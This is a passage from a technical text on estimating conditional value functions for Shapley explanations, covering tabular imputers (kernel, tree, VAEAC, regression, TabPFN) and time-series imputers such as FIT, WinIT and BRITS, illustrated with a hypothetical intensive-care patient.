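At the small bandwidth, the estimate depends almost entirely on the first record's blood pressure. It has little bias because that record is very similar to the patient, but it is noisy because so few records contribute. The larger bandwidth reduces the noise by including less similar patients. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and the method becomes marginal imputation.

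Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ with a version of the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalizes flexibility. Strictly, the analyst should repeat this for every coalition and every prediction. Because that is slow, Aas and colleagues also try using one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1 everywhere. To reduce the number of model runs, the method uses only the records with the largest weights, keeping enough to make up, for example, 90% of the total weight.

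The imputer that copies values from similar records makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but similar records become scarce as the number of known features grows. A hospital may have many patients of about 71 with a heart rate near 118, but few who also match on ten laboratory results. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest copying from similar records when at most three features are known and using the Gaussian or copula imputer when more are known. Their distance measure also requires numerical features. Olsen and colleagues mention Gower's distance, which can also compare categories, as a possible replacement.

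### Conditional inference trees

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, use a decision tree to determine which records are similar. For each coalition, they fit a tree with the known features as inputs and all the removed features together as the response. The tree repeatedly splits the training records into two groups.

1. For each known feature, test the hypothesis that the removed features are independent of it.
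2. Combine the tests. If they give no sufficient evidence of dependence, stop splitting this group.
3. Otherwise, pick the known feature with the smallest p-value, choose a cut-off for it, and divide the group there.

Ordinary decision trees search for the feature and the cut-off at the same time, which favours features with many possible cut-offs. Conditional inference trees avoid this bias by choosing the feature first.

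To fill in the removed features, the imputer finds the patient's final group, called a leaf, and copies values from randomly drawn records in it. For the coalition of age and heart rate, the leaf might contain everyone over 60 with a heart rate above 105. When several features are missing, the imputer copies them all from the same record, so the combination is one that a real patient had. Because leaves are often small, the same record can be drawn many times. The software then runs the model once for that record and weights the result by how many times it was drawn.

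The significance level controls the size of the tree. Redelmeier and colleagues use 0.5 in their simulations, far above the conventional 0.05, which produces deeper trees with smaller leaves. A tree that is too deep fits noise, while one that is too shallow puts dissimilar patients in the same leaf. A tree with no splits gives marginal imputation.

Trees handle numbers and categories without recoding, and they can represent many kinds of dependence. But they treat everyone in a leaf alike, so missing values for patients with heart rates of 106 and 150 could be filled in from the same records. The main drawback is that every coalition needs its own tree.

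### VAEAC, one network for all coalitions

A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC) learns all the conditional distributions at once. *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov, 2018) introduced it for repairing incomplete datasets and filling in missing parts of images. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to Shapley values for tabular data. Frye and colleagues had used a similar generator a year earlier.

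To generate a record, an ordinary variational autoencoder first draws a short list of numbers, $z$, called the latent variables. A neural network called the decoder then turns $z$ into a distribution over the features. The latent variables have no fixed meaning, but training can make them represent broad patterns. For example, one region of $z$ might correspond to patients in shock, with low blood pressure and a fast heart rate.

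VAEAC uses three networks:

- The full encoder takes the complete record and outputs a distribution over $z$.
- The masked encoder takes only the known features and outputs a distribution over $z$.
- The decoder takes $z$ and the known features and outputs a distribution over the removed features.

All three networks also receive the mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which features are missing. The networks need an input of fixed length, so the masked encoder gets a zero in place of each missing value, and the mask shows which zeros to ignore. Both encoders output a separate Gaussian for each latent variable in $z$. The decoder outputs a separate Gaussian for each numerical feature and a probability for each option of a categorical feature.

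Once the networks are trained, imputing our patient's blood pressure takes four steps.

1. Give the masked encoder the age of 71, the heart rate of 118, a zero for blood pressure and the mask. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable.
2. Draw $K$ versions of $z$ from these Gaussians.
3. Give each version to the decoder, along with the known features. The decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for blood pressure, which differ from one version to the next.
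4. Draw one blood pressure from each of the $K$ distributions and run the model on the completed records.

Each blood pressure is drawn from a Gaussian, but the draws together can have a different distribution, such as one with two peaks. They come from a mixture with one Gaussian for each value of $z$, and such a mixture can approximate any smooth distribution. If heart rate and blood pressure are both missing, the decoder draws them independently given $z$, so any dependence between them must come from $z$, as in the example of patients in shock.

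Training should make the true values of the missing features as probable as possible. The exact probability is an average over all possible values of $z$, which is too hard to compute, so VAEAC maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\varphi(z\mid x,S)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x_{\bar S}\mid z, x_S, S)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\varphi(z\mid x,S)\,\big\|\,p_\psi(z\mid x_S,S)\bigr).$$

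Here $p_\varphi$ is the full encoder, $p_\psi$ the masked encoder and $p_\theta$ the decoder. The first term rewards the decoder for giving high probability to the real values of the hidden features. The second term penalizes differences between the two encoders' distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For each training record, the procedure hides a random set of features. By default, every feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, which makes all coalitions equally likely. The full encoder still receives the hidden values, so if a patient's blood pressure of 84 is hidden, it can produce a $z$ that suits low pressure. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the 84 from this $z$, the age and the heart rate. The penalty pushes the masked encoder, which receives only the age and heart rate, towards giving that $z$ a reasonable probability. The full encoder is used only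 during training.

Random draws would normally block the gradient calculations that train neural networks. VAEAC therefore computes $z$ as a mean plus a standard deviation times random noise (the "reparameterization trick"), so gradients can pass through the mean and standard deviation. Weak penalties stop the masked encoder's outputs from growing without limit. Ivanov and colleagues also add skip connections, which carry details from the masked encoder to the decoder without passing through $z$.

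If a training record is actually missing some features, the procedure always hides them and leaves them out of the score. The Gaussian, copula, empirical and tree imputers have no built-in way to learn from incomplete records.

The random masks don't have to follow a 50% rule. With many features, analysts usually evaluate only a sample of the coalitions, and Olsen and colleagues propose in their 2021 paper that the masks should match that sample. The network then trains only on coalitions that the explanation uses, in proportion to how often each appears in the sample.

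The main advantage of a VAEAC over trees is that one trained model covers every coalition, but it has many more parameters than the Gaussian imputer. Olsen and colleagues used a VAEAC with 18,724 parameters in their low-dimensional simulations, even with only 100 training records. They point out that a record with $M$ features can be masked in $2^M$ ways, which gives the network many more training examples. However, masked copies of one patient's record don't contain information about new patients, so they can't fully make up for a small dataset.

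Later work has tried to avoid specialized designs. In *Posterior Matching for Arbitrary Conditioning*, Strauss and Oliva (2022) present a way to make an existing type of variational autoencoder condition on any subset of features without changing the autoencoder.

### Estimating the value function by regression

All the imputers above learn to produce realistic patients, although the explanation needs only one number for each coalition, the model's average output. Regression can estimate that number directly. For any guess $c$, we can write $f(X) - c$ as $(f(X) - v(S)) + (v(S) - c)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero because $v(S)$ is the mean of $f(X)$ given the known features, which leaves

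$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the expected squared error is smallest at $c = v(S)$. A regression trained with squared error loss to predict $f(x)$ from the features in $S$ therefore estimates $v(S)$ for every possible patient.

Separate regression fits one regression for each coalition. For the coalition of age and heart rate, the analyst runs the hospital's model on every complete training record, keeps only those two columns, and fits a regression that predicts the model's output from them. Its prediction for age 71 and heart rate 118 is the estimate of $v(\text{age, heart rate})$.

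Separate regression, like the early method of retraining the classifier, fits a model without some of the features. It predicts the existing model's output for each patient rather than whether the patient died, so it still describes the model the doctor is using. It also runs that model only on real records, never on artificial combinations of feature values.

Any regression method that minimizes squared error works if it is flexible enough. In the earlier example, two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8. For the model $2x_1$, a linear regression on $x_2$ gives $1.6x_2$, which is exactly $v(\{2\})$. For the model $x_1^2$, the true value is $0.36 + 0.64x_2^2$, but the best-fitting straight line is constant at 1, so when $x_2 = 2$ the regression estimates 1 instead of 2.92. Besides linear regression, Olsen and colleagues use generalized additive models, which add up a smooth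 curve for each feature; projection pursuit regression, which applies smooth curves to weighted sums of features; random forests; and boosted trees.

Separate regression moves computation from explaining to training, so it suits an analyst with many predictions to explain. To explain 250 predictions with eight features and 250 draws per coalition, a sampling method may need 15,875,000 runs of the model. Separate regression needs only one run for each of 1,000 training records, but it also requires fitting 254 regressions. In one of Olsen and colleagues' experiments, fitting them all took less than a second with linear regression and almost an hour with random forests. Once fitted, the random forests took about five seconds to estimate $v(S)$ for all 250 predictions.

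### Surrogate regression

Surrogate regression replaces the 254 regressions with one. As with VAEAC, the input must be the same length for every coalition, so Olsen and colleagues set the removed features to zero and add an indicator for each feature, which is 1 if the feature is removed. They turn each training record into one row per coalition, leaving out the empty and full ones. If our patient were in the training data, their record would become the following six rows.

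| Age | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Age removed | Heart rate removed | Blood pressure removed | Target $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 118 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 84 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 71 | 118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 71 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 118 | 84 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The indicators let the regression distinguish a removed value from a real zero, which matters for features such as the number of previous admissions. The target is 30% in every row for this patient because the model's prediction for the patient doesn't change. The regression may still return a different value for a given coalition, because other patients aged 71 have different predicted risks. Their rows that keep only age have the same input but different targets, and the regression minimizes squared error by predicting the average of those targets,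 which is $v(\text{age})$.

The number of rows grows quickly with the number of features. A thousand records give 254,000 rows with eight features and more than 65 million with sixteen. A neural network can be trained without storing this table by drawing a random coalition each time a record is used. Frye and colleagues trained a network this way, sampling coalitions according to the Shapley weights and marking removed features with a value that never occurs in the data, without separate indicators. Olsen and colleagues instead set removed features to zero and use indicators to mark them. They also give the network each record twice, once with a random set of features removed and once with all the others removed, to make training more stable.

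A single regression can share what it learns between coalitions, but it must also represent all of them, which severely restricts simple methods. With the columns in the table above, a linear regression has to use the same coefficient for heart rate whether or not blood pressure is known. Separate linear regressions could use a smaller coefficient when blood pressure is known.

### Regression with TabPFN

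Separate regression with large neural networks used to be impractical because the analyst had to train one for every coalition. Olsen and Christensen avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network that can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its developers trained it on more than 100 million synthetic tables, so it learned a general procedure for predicting one column from the others.

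To use TabPFN, the analyst supplies a table of examples with known answers, called the context, and new rows without answers. TabPFN processes both together and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. For the coalition of age and heart rate, the context contains those two columns, with the hospital model's predicted risks as the answers. The new row contains our patient's age and heart rate, and the output is an estimate of $v(\text{age, heart rate})$. For the next coalition, the analyst changes the columns and runs TabPFN again.

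Each estimate still requires a pass through a large network. By default, TabPFN averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs. Using only one pass cut the prediction time in Olsen and Christensen's simulation from 134 seconds to 18.

TabPFN can also do surrogate regression, because it accepts tables with missing values. Olsen and Christensen try two main ways of presenting the missing values. In the direct approach, the context contains complete training records, and only the new row has gaps. For the coalition of age and heart rate, our patient's blood pressure is blank, but every example in the context includes a blood pressure. TabPFN must then rely on what it learned about missing values from the synthetic tables, and Olsen and Christensen suspect that few of those tables had entire columns missing.

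In the augmented approach, the context also has gaps. For every coalition, the analyst takes a sample of training records and replaces the removed features with missing-value markers, where the six rows above used zeros. This gives TabPFN examples of each pattern of gaps. The context holds at most 50,000 rows, the standard maximum for version 2.5, divided equally among the coalitions. Each coalition gets about 197 records with eight features, but only about three with fourteen.

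A variation uses a separate context for each coalition size. With eight features, there are 70 coalitions of size four, so a context for that size alone can hold about 714 records per coalition. Larger contexts would allow more examples, and the enterprise version of TabPFN accepts up to a million rows, but each additional row slows predictions.

These methods can explain any model, with TabPFN used only to estimate $v(S)$. When TabPFN is the model being explained, the shapiq package has an option that deletes the removed columns from both its context and the patient's row. This is like the older method of retraining a model without some features, but it takes little computation because TabPFN needs no training. Because the context still contains the real outcomes, the result is, as with retraining, what the model would predict with fewer columns. This can differ from the average of TabPFN's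 predictions with all columns.

### What the software offers

The R package *shapr* implements most of these methods, including the Gaussian, copula, empirical, tree and VAEAC imputers, as well as separate and surrogate regression. Jullum and colleagues also provide *shaprpy*, which makes the same methods available for models written in Python. With every method, *shapr* passes the estimated values to the same extended version of KernelSHAP.

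shapiq's current documentation lists six imputers. One uses marginal draws and another uses a fixed baseline. Three are conditional, based on a Gaussian distribution, a Gaussian copula and a generative model fitted to background data. The sixth, for TabPFN, deletes the columns of missing features.

The default number of draws also varies. In shapiq, the copula imputer uses 100 and the generative imputer uses 10. In the first worked example, the standard error of $v(\text{age, heart rate})$ would be about 0.5 percentage points with 100 draws and 1.6 with 10, even if both imputers drew from exactly the right distribution.

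## Recurrent networks as imputers for time series

The tabular imputers treat a record as an unordered list of features. An analyst could use one on an hourly intensive-care chart by giving every reading its own column. With 28 measurements an hour for 48 hours, that makes 1,344 columns, and a Gaussian imputer would need about 900,000 parameters. It would also have to learn separately for every hour that blood pressure tends to stay close to its value an hour earlier.

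A recurrent neural network learns such a pattern once and applies it at every step. It reads the series in order and carries forward a list of numbers, called the state, that summarises the values so far. The same network can therefore handle charts of different lengths, such as two hours or forty.

### From the past to a distribution

A common recurrent network is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). At step $t$ it combines the old state $h_{t-1}$ with the new observations $x_t$:

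$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\bigl(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\bigr), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$ and mixes it with the old state. The closer an entry of $z_t$ is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the old number, and an entry near 0 can preserve it for many steps. The entries of $r_t$ control how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$.

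The state has a fixed length, so it has to discard most of a long history. To make a generator, the designer adds a layer that converts the state into a mean and a variance for each feature's next value. Training needs only recorded series, not outcome labels. At each step, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the predicted distribution assigns to the actual next value.

To fill a longer gap, the imputer can draw the next value, feed it back into the network as if it had been observed, and repeat. Alternatively, the last layer can return a distribution for each of the next several steps at once. This is faster, but it loses the correlation between neighbouring draws unless the layer also predicts their covariance.

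### One gap in a simple series

An autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before, shows what an ideal imputer should return. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.19. The series then has mean 0 and variance 1, because $0.9^2 + 0.19 = 1$. If the last known value is 1, the value $k$ steps later has mean $0.9^k$ and variance $1 - 0.9^{2k}$. If a single value is missing between known values $a$ and $b$, it has mean $0.9(a+b)/1.81$ and variance $0.19/1.81$.

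| Known values | Mean | Variance | Chance of exceeding 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 7% |
| A 1 one step earlier | 0.90 | 0.19 | 8% |
| A 1 ten steps earlier | 0.35 | 0.88 | 11% |
| A 1 on each side | 0.99 | 0.10 | 6% |

The last column is the value function for a model that outputs 1 when the missing value exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Filling the gap with the mean would give 0 in every row.

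Forward imputation gradually turns into marginal imputation as a gap gets longer. Ten steps after the last known value, the forward imputer's distribution is already close to the overall one. Using the known value after the gap as well prevents this. For example, if nine values are missing and the known value at each end is 1, a forward imputer gives the middle value a mean of 0.59 and a variance of 0.65, whereas an imputer that uses both ends gives it a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.48.

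### FIT and the newest readings

Many clinical models update their prediction every hour. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) designed Feature Importance in Time (FIT) to find which of the newest readings account for the latest change in the prediction.

FIT measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in VAEAC's training objective. For two distributions over the outcomes $y$,

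$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. Write $X_{0:t}$ for all readings up to time $t$ and $x_{S,t}$ for the readings at time $t$ of the features in $S$. The score is

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\bigr).$$

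The first divergence measures the whole change since the previous hour. The second measures the part of that change left unexplained when only the new readings in $S$ are known.

In a hypothetical example, a patient's predicted risk rises from 14% to 30% within an hour, which gives a first divergence of 0.085.

| The only new reading known | Predicted risk | Unexplained part | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
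| Blood pressure | 26% | 0.004 | 0.081 |
| Heart rate | 16% | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| Breathing rate | 10% | 0.154 | −0.069 |

Blood pressure alone explains nearly all of the rise. The breathing rate has a negative score because, on its own, it lowers the prediction.

The risks in the second column come from FIT's generator, which is a recurrent model with latent variables, a design that Junyoung Chung and colleagues introduced in 2015. A GRU summarises the past and produces a Gaussian distribution for a latent vector $Z$. Given a draw of $Z$, the generator returns a joint Gaussian for all the next readings, with a full covariance matrix. FIT can then condition on the features it keeps, using the same formulas as the tabular Gaussian imputer.

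For example, the generator might predict a blood pressure of 100 (standard deviation 10) and a heart rate of 105 (standard deviation 8), with a correlation of −0.5. If the actual pressure is 84, the predicted heart rate rises to 111.4 and its standard deviation falls to 6.9. The generator therefore draws heart rates that fit both the patient's history and the new blood pressure.

After training the generator, FIT repeats these steps for every hour $t$ and every set $S$ of interest:

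1. Run the explained model on the readings up to $t$ and on the readings up to $t-1$.
2. Give the generator the readings up to $t-1$ and obtain a joint Gaussian for hour $t$.
3. Condition this Gaussian on the real readings in $S$ and draw $L$ sets of values for the other features.
4. Run the model on each completed input and average the $L$ outputs.
5. Compute the two divergences and subtract.

Tonekaboni and colleagues report that the loop takes about 350 seconds for a batch of 200 patients with 27 features over 48 hours, while DeepLIFT, which uses the network's gradients, takes 5 seconds. The generator still seems worth using, because FIT's performance fell almost to chance in one of their simulations when they carried the previous values forward instead.

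FIT computes each score from only one partial coalition, the entire past plus the new readings in $S$, whereas a Shapley value averages over many. If two new readings carry the same information, each can explain the whole change, and both receive the full score. The scores therefore need not add up to the change in the prediction. As with other conditional methods, a reading that the model doesn't use can also get credit because it helps predict one that the model does use.

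Another weakness of the formula is that FIT takes $p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})$ from the model's output an hour earlier, without imputing anything. If a model lowers its predicted risk by a fixed amount each hour and ignores every reading, the imputed values cannot affect its output, so the second divergence is zero for all features. The first is not zero, so every feature gets the full score for a change that none of them caused. Averaging the model's output over draws of all the readings at hour $t$ would give a reference without this problem.

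### WinIT and delayed effects

FIT can credit only the readings that arrived with the latest prediction. If a drop in blood pressure at hour 10 raises the predicted risk at hour 12, the drop belongs to the past that FIT holds fixed. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) address this with Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*. In their simulation with a two-step delay, WinIT almost always found the cause, while FIT almost never did. They also noticed that on hospital data, FIT tends to mark many features as important in the same hour, as one would expect if the passage of time itself shifts the prediction.

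WinIT works in the opposite direction from FIT, removing the feature of interest and keeping the others. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the size of the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the features in $S$ are unknown from step $a$ through step $b$. Leung and colleagues measure it by adding up the absolute changes in the outcome probabilities. The importance of the reading at $a$ for the prediction at $b$ is

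$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b,$$

with $I(S,b,b) = i(S)_b^b$ for the latest reading.

The subtraction is necessary because later readings usually contain much of the same information as an earlier one. Hiding only the blood pressure at hour 10 might not change the prediction if the readings at hours 11 and 12 were equally low. Suppose the predicted risk at hour 12 changes by 14 points when blood pressure is unknown from hour 10 onwards, by 5 when it is unknown from hour 11 onwards, and by 2 when it is unknown only at hour 12. Subtraction then gives the readings at hours 10, 11 and 12 scores of 9, 3 and 2 points.

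These scores add up to 14, the effect of hiding all three, because the intermediate terms cancel. The same happens for any window. This resembles the efficiency property of Shapley values, but WinIT uses only one ordering, revealing the readings from earliest to latest. Earlier readings therefore receive all the credit for information they share with later ones.

The autoregressive series shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model outputs the latest value, and the last three values are 0, 1 and 1. With the final two values unknown, the expected output is 0, so the change is 1. With only the last one unknown, the expected output is 0.9, so the change is 0.1. WinIT gives the middle value the difference between these changes, 0.9, and the last value 0.1, although the model uses only the last. These scores make sense as a measure of when the information arrived, but they don't describe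 the model's formula.

WinIT gives each reading one score by averaging the reading's importance over the predictions in the following window. Leung and colleagues used ten-step windows in their main tests, with a one-layer GRU of 50 units as the generator.

This generator ignores some of the information it should use. When WinIT removes blood pressure from hours 10 to 12, the patient's heart rate for those hours stays in the input. The correct fill would come from

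$$p\bigl(X^{S}_{a:b} \mid X_{1:a-1},\, X^{\bar S}_{a:b}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features that stay. The generator instead draws from $p(X^{S}_{a:b} \mid X_{1:a-1})$, using only the past before the window. The two distributions agree only if the removed feature is independent of the others inside the window once the past is known. In a patient going into shock, heart rate rises as blood pressure falls. A fill based on a stable past can then combine normal pressures with the racing pulse that the monitor recorded.

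This can change the score a lot. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 and the model $2x_1$, removing $x_1$ changes the expected output by 0.4 if the imputer uses $x_2$ and by 2 if it ignores $x_2$. The larger figure measures the effect that Janzing and colleagues ask about, that of setting an input without disturbing the rest. But WinIT still conditions on the feature's own past, so its value function is neither fully marginal nor fully conditional. The approximation also reintroduces the off-distribution inputs that a learned generator should avoid.

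WinIT's Gaussian has a diagonal covariance, so draws at different steps are independent given the past. In the autoregressive series, the difference between the ninth and tenth missing values should have a standard deviation of 0.45, but independent draws give 1.3. A model that reacts to sudden jumps may therefore respond to jumps the imputer created. A full covariance matrix for 28 features over ten hours would avoid these artificial jumps, but the network would have to predict 39,340 separate entries.

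Leung and colleagues average three draws and report that using more made no significant difference to their benchmark results. This supports using three draws to rank readings across many predictions, but a single estimate is less reliable. If the outputs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average of three has a standard error of about three points.

### Imputers that read in both directions

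Most recurrent imputers come from work on repairing incomplete data, where the values after a gap are usually available. The best known is Bidirectional Recurrent Imputation for Time Series, which Cao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BRITS*, built from two recurrent networks. One reads the series forwards and the other reads it backwards. The forward network does the following at each step:

1. Estimate every feature from the state, $\hat x_t = W_x h_{t-1} + b_x$.
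2. Put these estimates in the places of missing readings and keep the real readings.
3. Estimate each feature again from the other features at the same moment, and mix the two estimates with a learned weight.
4. Shrink the old state according to how long each feature has been missing, then update it with the completed readings.

The shrinkage factor is $\gamma_t = \exp\{-\max(0, W_\gamma\delta_t + b_\gamma)\}$, where $\delta_t$ holds the time since each feature's last reading. If one entry of the state decayed at a rate of 0.1 per hour, about 90% of it would remain after an hour and 30% after twelve. A reading's influence therefore fades with time, much as it does in the autoregressive series.

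The backward network repeats the procedure on the reversed series. BRITS averages the two estimates, and a penalty during training discourages them from disagreeing.

When a value is missing, the network has no error to learn from at that step. If readings 5 to 7 are missing, its estimates can be checked only when it uses them to predict reading 8. BRITS passes the error from that prediction back through the estimates to correct them. M-RNN, an earlier bidirectional imputer by Jinsung Yoon and colleagues, treats its estimates as constants during training and doesn't model how missing features relate to one another. When Cao and colleagues stopped BRITS from passing errors back through its estimates, training became unstable and the network soon overfitted.

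They also tested a version that reads only forwards, which directly measures what reading backwards adds. The figures are mean absolute errors.

| Imputer | Beijing air quality | Intensive-care readings | Body-worn sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-RNN | 14.24 | 0.451 | 0.248 |
| BRITS, forwards only | 12.19 | 0.300 | 0.248 |
| BRITS | 11.56 | 0.281 | 0.219 |

Reading in both directions reduced the error by 5%, 6% and 12%. In the autoregressive series, using both neighbours of a single gap reduces the typical error by 26%. The reduction is smaller on real data, partly because the other features already help fill the gap.

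Averaging the two directions equally is a rough rule. When the values on both sides of the gap are 1, each direction predicts 0.9 and so does their average, although the correct mean is 0.99. This raises the expected squared error only slightly, from 0.105 to 0.113. The increase is much larger at the end of a series, where the backward network has no later value to start from. If it returns the overall mean of 0, the average drops from 0.9 to 0.45.

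Gupta and Beheshti (2020), in *Time-series Imputation and Prediction with Bi-Directional Generative Adversarial Networks*, identify this as the reason BRITS predicts future values poorly. Their bidirectional network learns a weight for each direction's estimate that shrinks with the distance to the nearest reading in that direction, so the forward estimate can outweigh the backward one near the end of the series.

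BRITS and M-RNN also return only one value for each gap, which is a drawback for explanations. BRITS trains on absolute error, which favours the median. Running the explained model on one central value can miss outcomes that depend on an unusual reading, as the table for the autoregressive series shows. To estimate the model's average output, an analyst needs a version of these imputers that predicts a distribution and draws from it.

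### Live prediction and whole-sequence classification

Forward imputers suit live prediction. When a model estimates a patient's risk at hour 12, the readings from hour 13 onwards don't exist yet. An imputer that uses the complete chart might fill in a low blood pressure at hour 12 because the patient collapsed at hour 15. The resulting $v(S)$ would depend on information that was unavailable at hour 12.

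An imputer can still use readings on both sides of a gap, as long as they were available at the time of the prediction. If an explanation of the hour-12 prediction removes only the blood pressure at hour 8, the pressures at hours 9 to 12 are known and conditional imputation should use them. An analyst can do this by running a bidirectional imputer on the chart cut off at hour 12. In FIT and WinIT, the gaps always extend to the moment of the prediction, so no later readings of the removed feature are available.

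Whole-sequence classification is different because the model receives the complete series before making a prediction. In Cao and colleagues' body-sensor task, for example, a model uses 40 time steps to classify whether a person is walking, sitting or falling. A removed segment has known values on both sides, so a bidirectional imputer matches the definition of $v(S)$.

A forward imputer's draws wouldn't line up with the values after the gap. When nine values are missing between two 1s in the autoregressive series, the last imputed value typically differs from the next real value by 1.1, compared with 0.45 between neighbouring values in the series. A classifier trained to detect falls could easily react to such a jump.

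BRITS can also learn to fill gaps and classify the sequence at the same time. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage because the class labels help shape the imputed values. When explaining a separate model, however, the imputed values should reflect the data, and values biased towards the correct label could exaggerate how informative the known readings are. Training BRITS without the classification loss avoids this bias.

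### Attention and diffusion

Newer imputers often drop the recurrent state. SAITS, which Wenjie Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses self-attention, in which each time step takes a weighted average of information from the other steps. A value from two days ago can contribute directly, without passing through hundreds of state updates. SAITS prevents each step from attending to itself, so it has to reconstruct a reading from the rest of the series. One attention block makes a first estimate, a second revises it, and a learned weighting combines the two into a single value for each gap.

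CSDI, a 2021 diffusion model from Yusuke Tashiro and colleagues, fills the gap with random noise and removes the noise over many small steps, guided by the known values. Starting again from new noise gives another plausible fill, so CSDI can supply the draws for a Monte Carlo estimate of $v(S)$. This takes a lot of computation, because a version with 50 denoising steps needs 5,000 passes through its network to produce 100 draws.

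| Imputer | Uses values after the gap | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| FIT's generator | No | Random draws |
| WinIT's generator | No | Random draws |
| BRITS, M-RNN | Yes | One value |
| SAITS | Yes | One value |
| CSDI | Yes | Random draws |

### How recurrent imputers now compare

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 28 imputers on eight datasets in *TSI-Bench* and found that none was best on all of them. When 10% of individual readings were missing, linear interpolation beat BRITS on both air-quality datasets and on road traffic. Newer comparisons are just as mixed, and accuracy seems to depend as much on the kind of gap as on the kind of network.

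BRITS still does well on scattered gaps in data with many related features. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (He, 2026) reports an error of 0.039 for BRITS on weather records with 21 measurements and a quarter of the values missing, compared with 0.062 for SAITS and 0.067 for linear interpolation. These results come from single training runs, but the differences are large.

The order reverses for continuous gaps in a single signal, where simple methods do better than learned imputers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine*, removed stretches of 15 to 60 minutes from glucose recordings. Linear interpolation had an average error of 6.3 mg/dL, compared with 8.4 for SAITS and 10.2 for BRITS. In a separate test on the same recordings, M-RNN did worse than filling every gap with the mean.

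Recurrent networks are still useful, however. The best imputer in that study, with an error of 5.7, starts with a bidirectional GRU and corrects its estimate with a transformer. Replacing the GRU with self-attention raised the error from 12.2 to 13.8 mg/dL across three patterns of missing data, though this result also comes from single runs.

The gaps used in training had a similar effect. For arterial pressure with scattered missing values, the same network had an error of 5.5 mmHg after training on gaps designed for glucose and 4.3 mmHg after training on a broad mixture, compared with 4.4 mmHg for linear interpolation. This matters for explanations because coalitions create unusual gaps, such as a feature that disappears for a whole day, and training on scattered missing readings includes few of these. Olsen and colleagues' advice for VAEAC, to train on the masks that the explanation will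 use, should also apply to time series.

Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, ran the broadest recent test, on 33 datasets and about 1.3 million windows. They removed 50% or 70% of the readings, or two or four whole days. The average error was 0.386 for SAITS, 0.506 for linear interpolation and 0.664 for CSDI. BRITS did worse than SAITS, but they gave each imputer one series at a time, so BRITS could not use its estimates from other features.

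TabPFN-TS performed best, at 0.293. It applies the tabular network TabPFN to time series without further training. It turns each time step into a row containing the time and its position in the day and the week, then predicts the missing values from the known rows. Its main drawback is that it is slow, taking about one second for a window of 672 steps on a high-end graphics processor.

CSDI performs better in *GenTS* (2026), which ranks it first among generative models on most of the datasets tested. The series there have only 24 steps, with 20% of the values missing. They are much shorter than the four-week windows in the study by Le Naour and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference in results.

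Most of these figures measure the distance between one estimate and the true value, whereas $v(S)$ depends on the whole distribution. A smooth fill can have a low error and still remove the peaks a model responds to. Huang and colleagues tested this by checking how well the filled series preserved the time that arterial pressure spent inside and outside the normal range. When the gaps fell on extreme pressures, linear interpolation recovered 14% of what a mean fill loses and their own imputer recovered 64%, although their average errors were almost the same, at 11.9 and 11.4 mmHg respectively.

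Le Naour and colleagues also scored predicted quantiles, which tests the spread of the predictions directly. TabPFN-TS had a loss of 0.241, and CSDI had 0.453. The comparison didn't include a recurrent imputer, so it doesn't show whether a GRU generator would represent uncertainty better or worse than these newer models.

### A forecaster that needs no fills

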